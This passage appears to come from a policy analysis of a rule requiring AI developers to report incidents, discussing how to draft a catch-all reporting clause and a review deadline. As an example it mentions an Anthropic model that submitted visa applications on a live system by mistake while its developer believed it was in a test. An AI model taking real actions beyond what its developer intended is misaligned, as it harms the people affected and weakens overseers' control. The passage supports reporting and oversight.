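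Courts often interpret a general phrase by the specific words around it, so a catch-all at the end of a list of cyberattacks might cover only things that resemble cyberattacks. Putting the catch-all in a separate clause with its own statement of purpose would reduce that risk. The rule should also stay in force if officials miss the review deadline. Otherwise, it could lapse in a busy year.

For example, the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted by mistake might not count as getting round a control, but Anthropic would report them under the catch-all. If other developers reported similar mistakes, the next review could add an item to the list for cases where a model acts on a live system while its developer believes the model is in a test.
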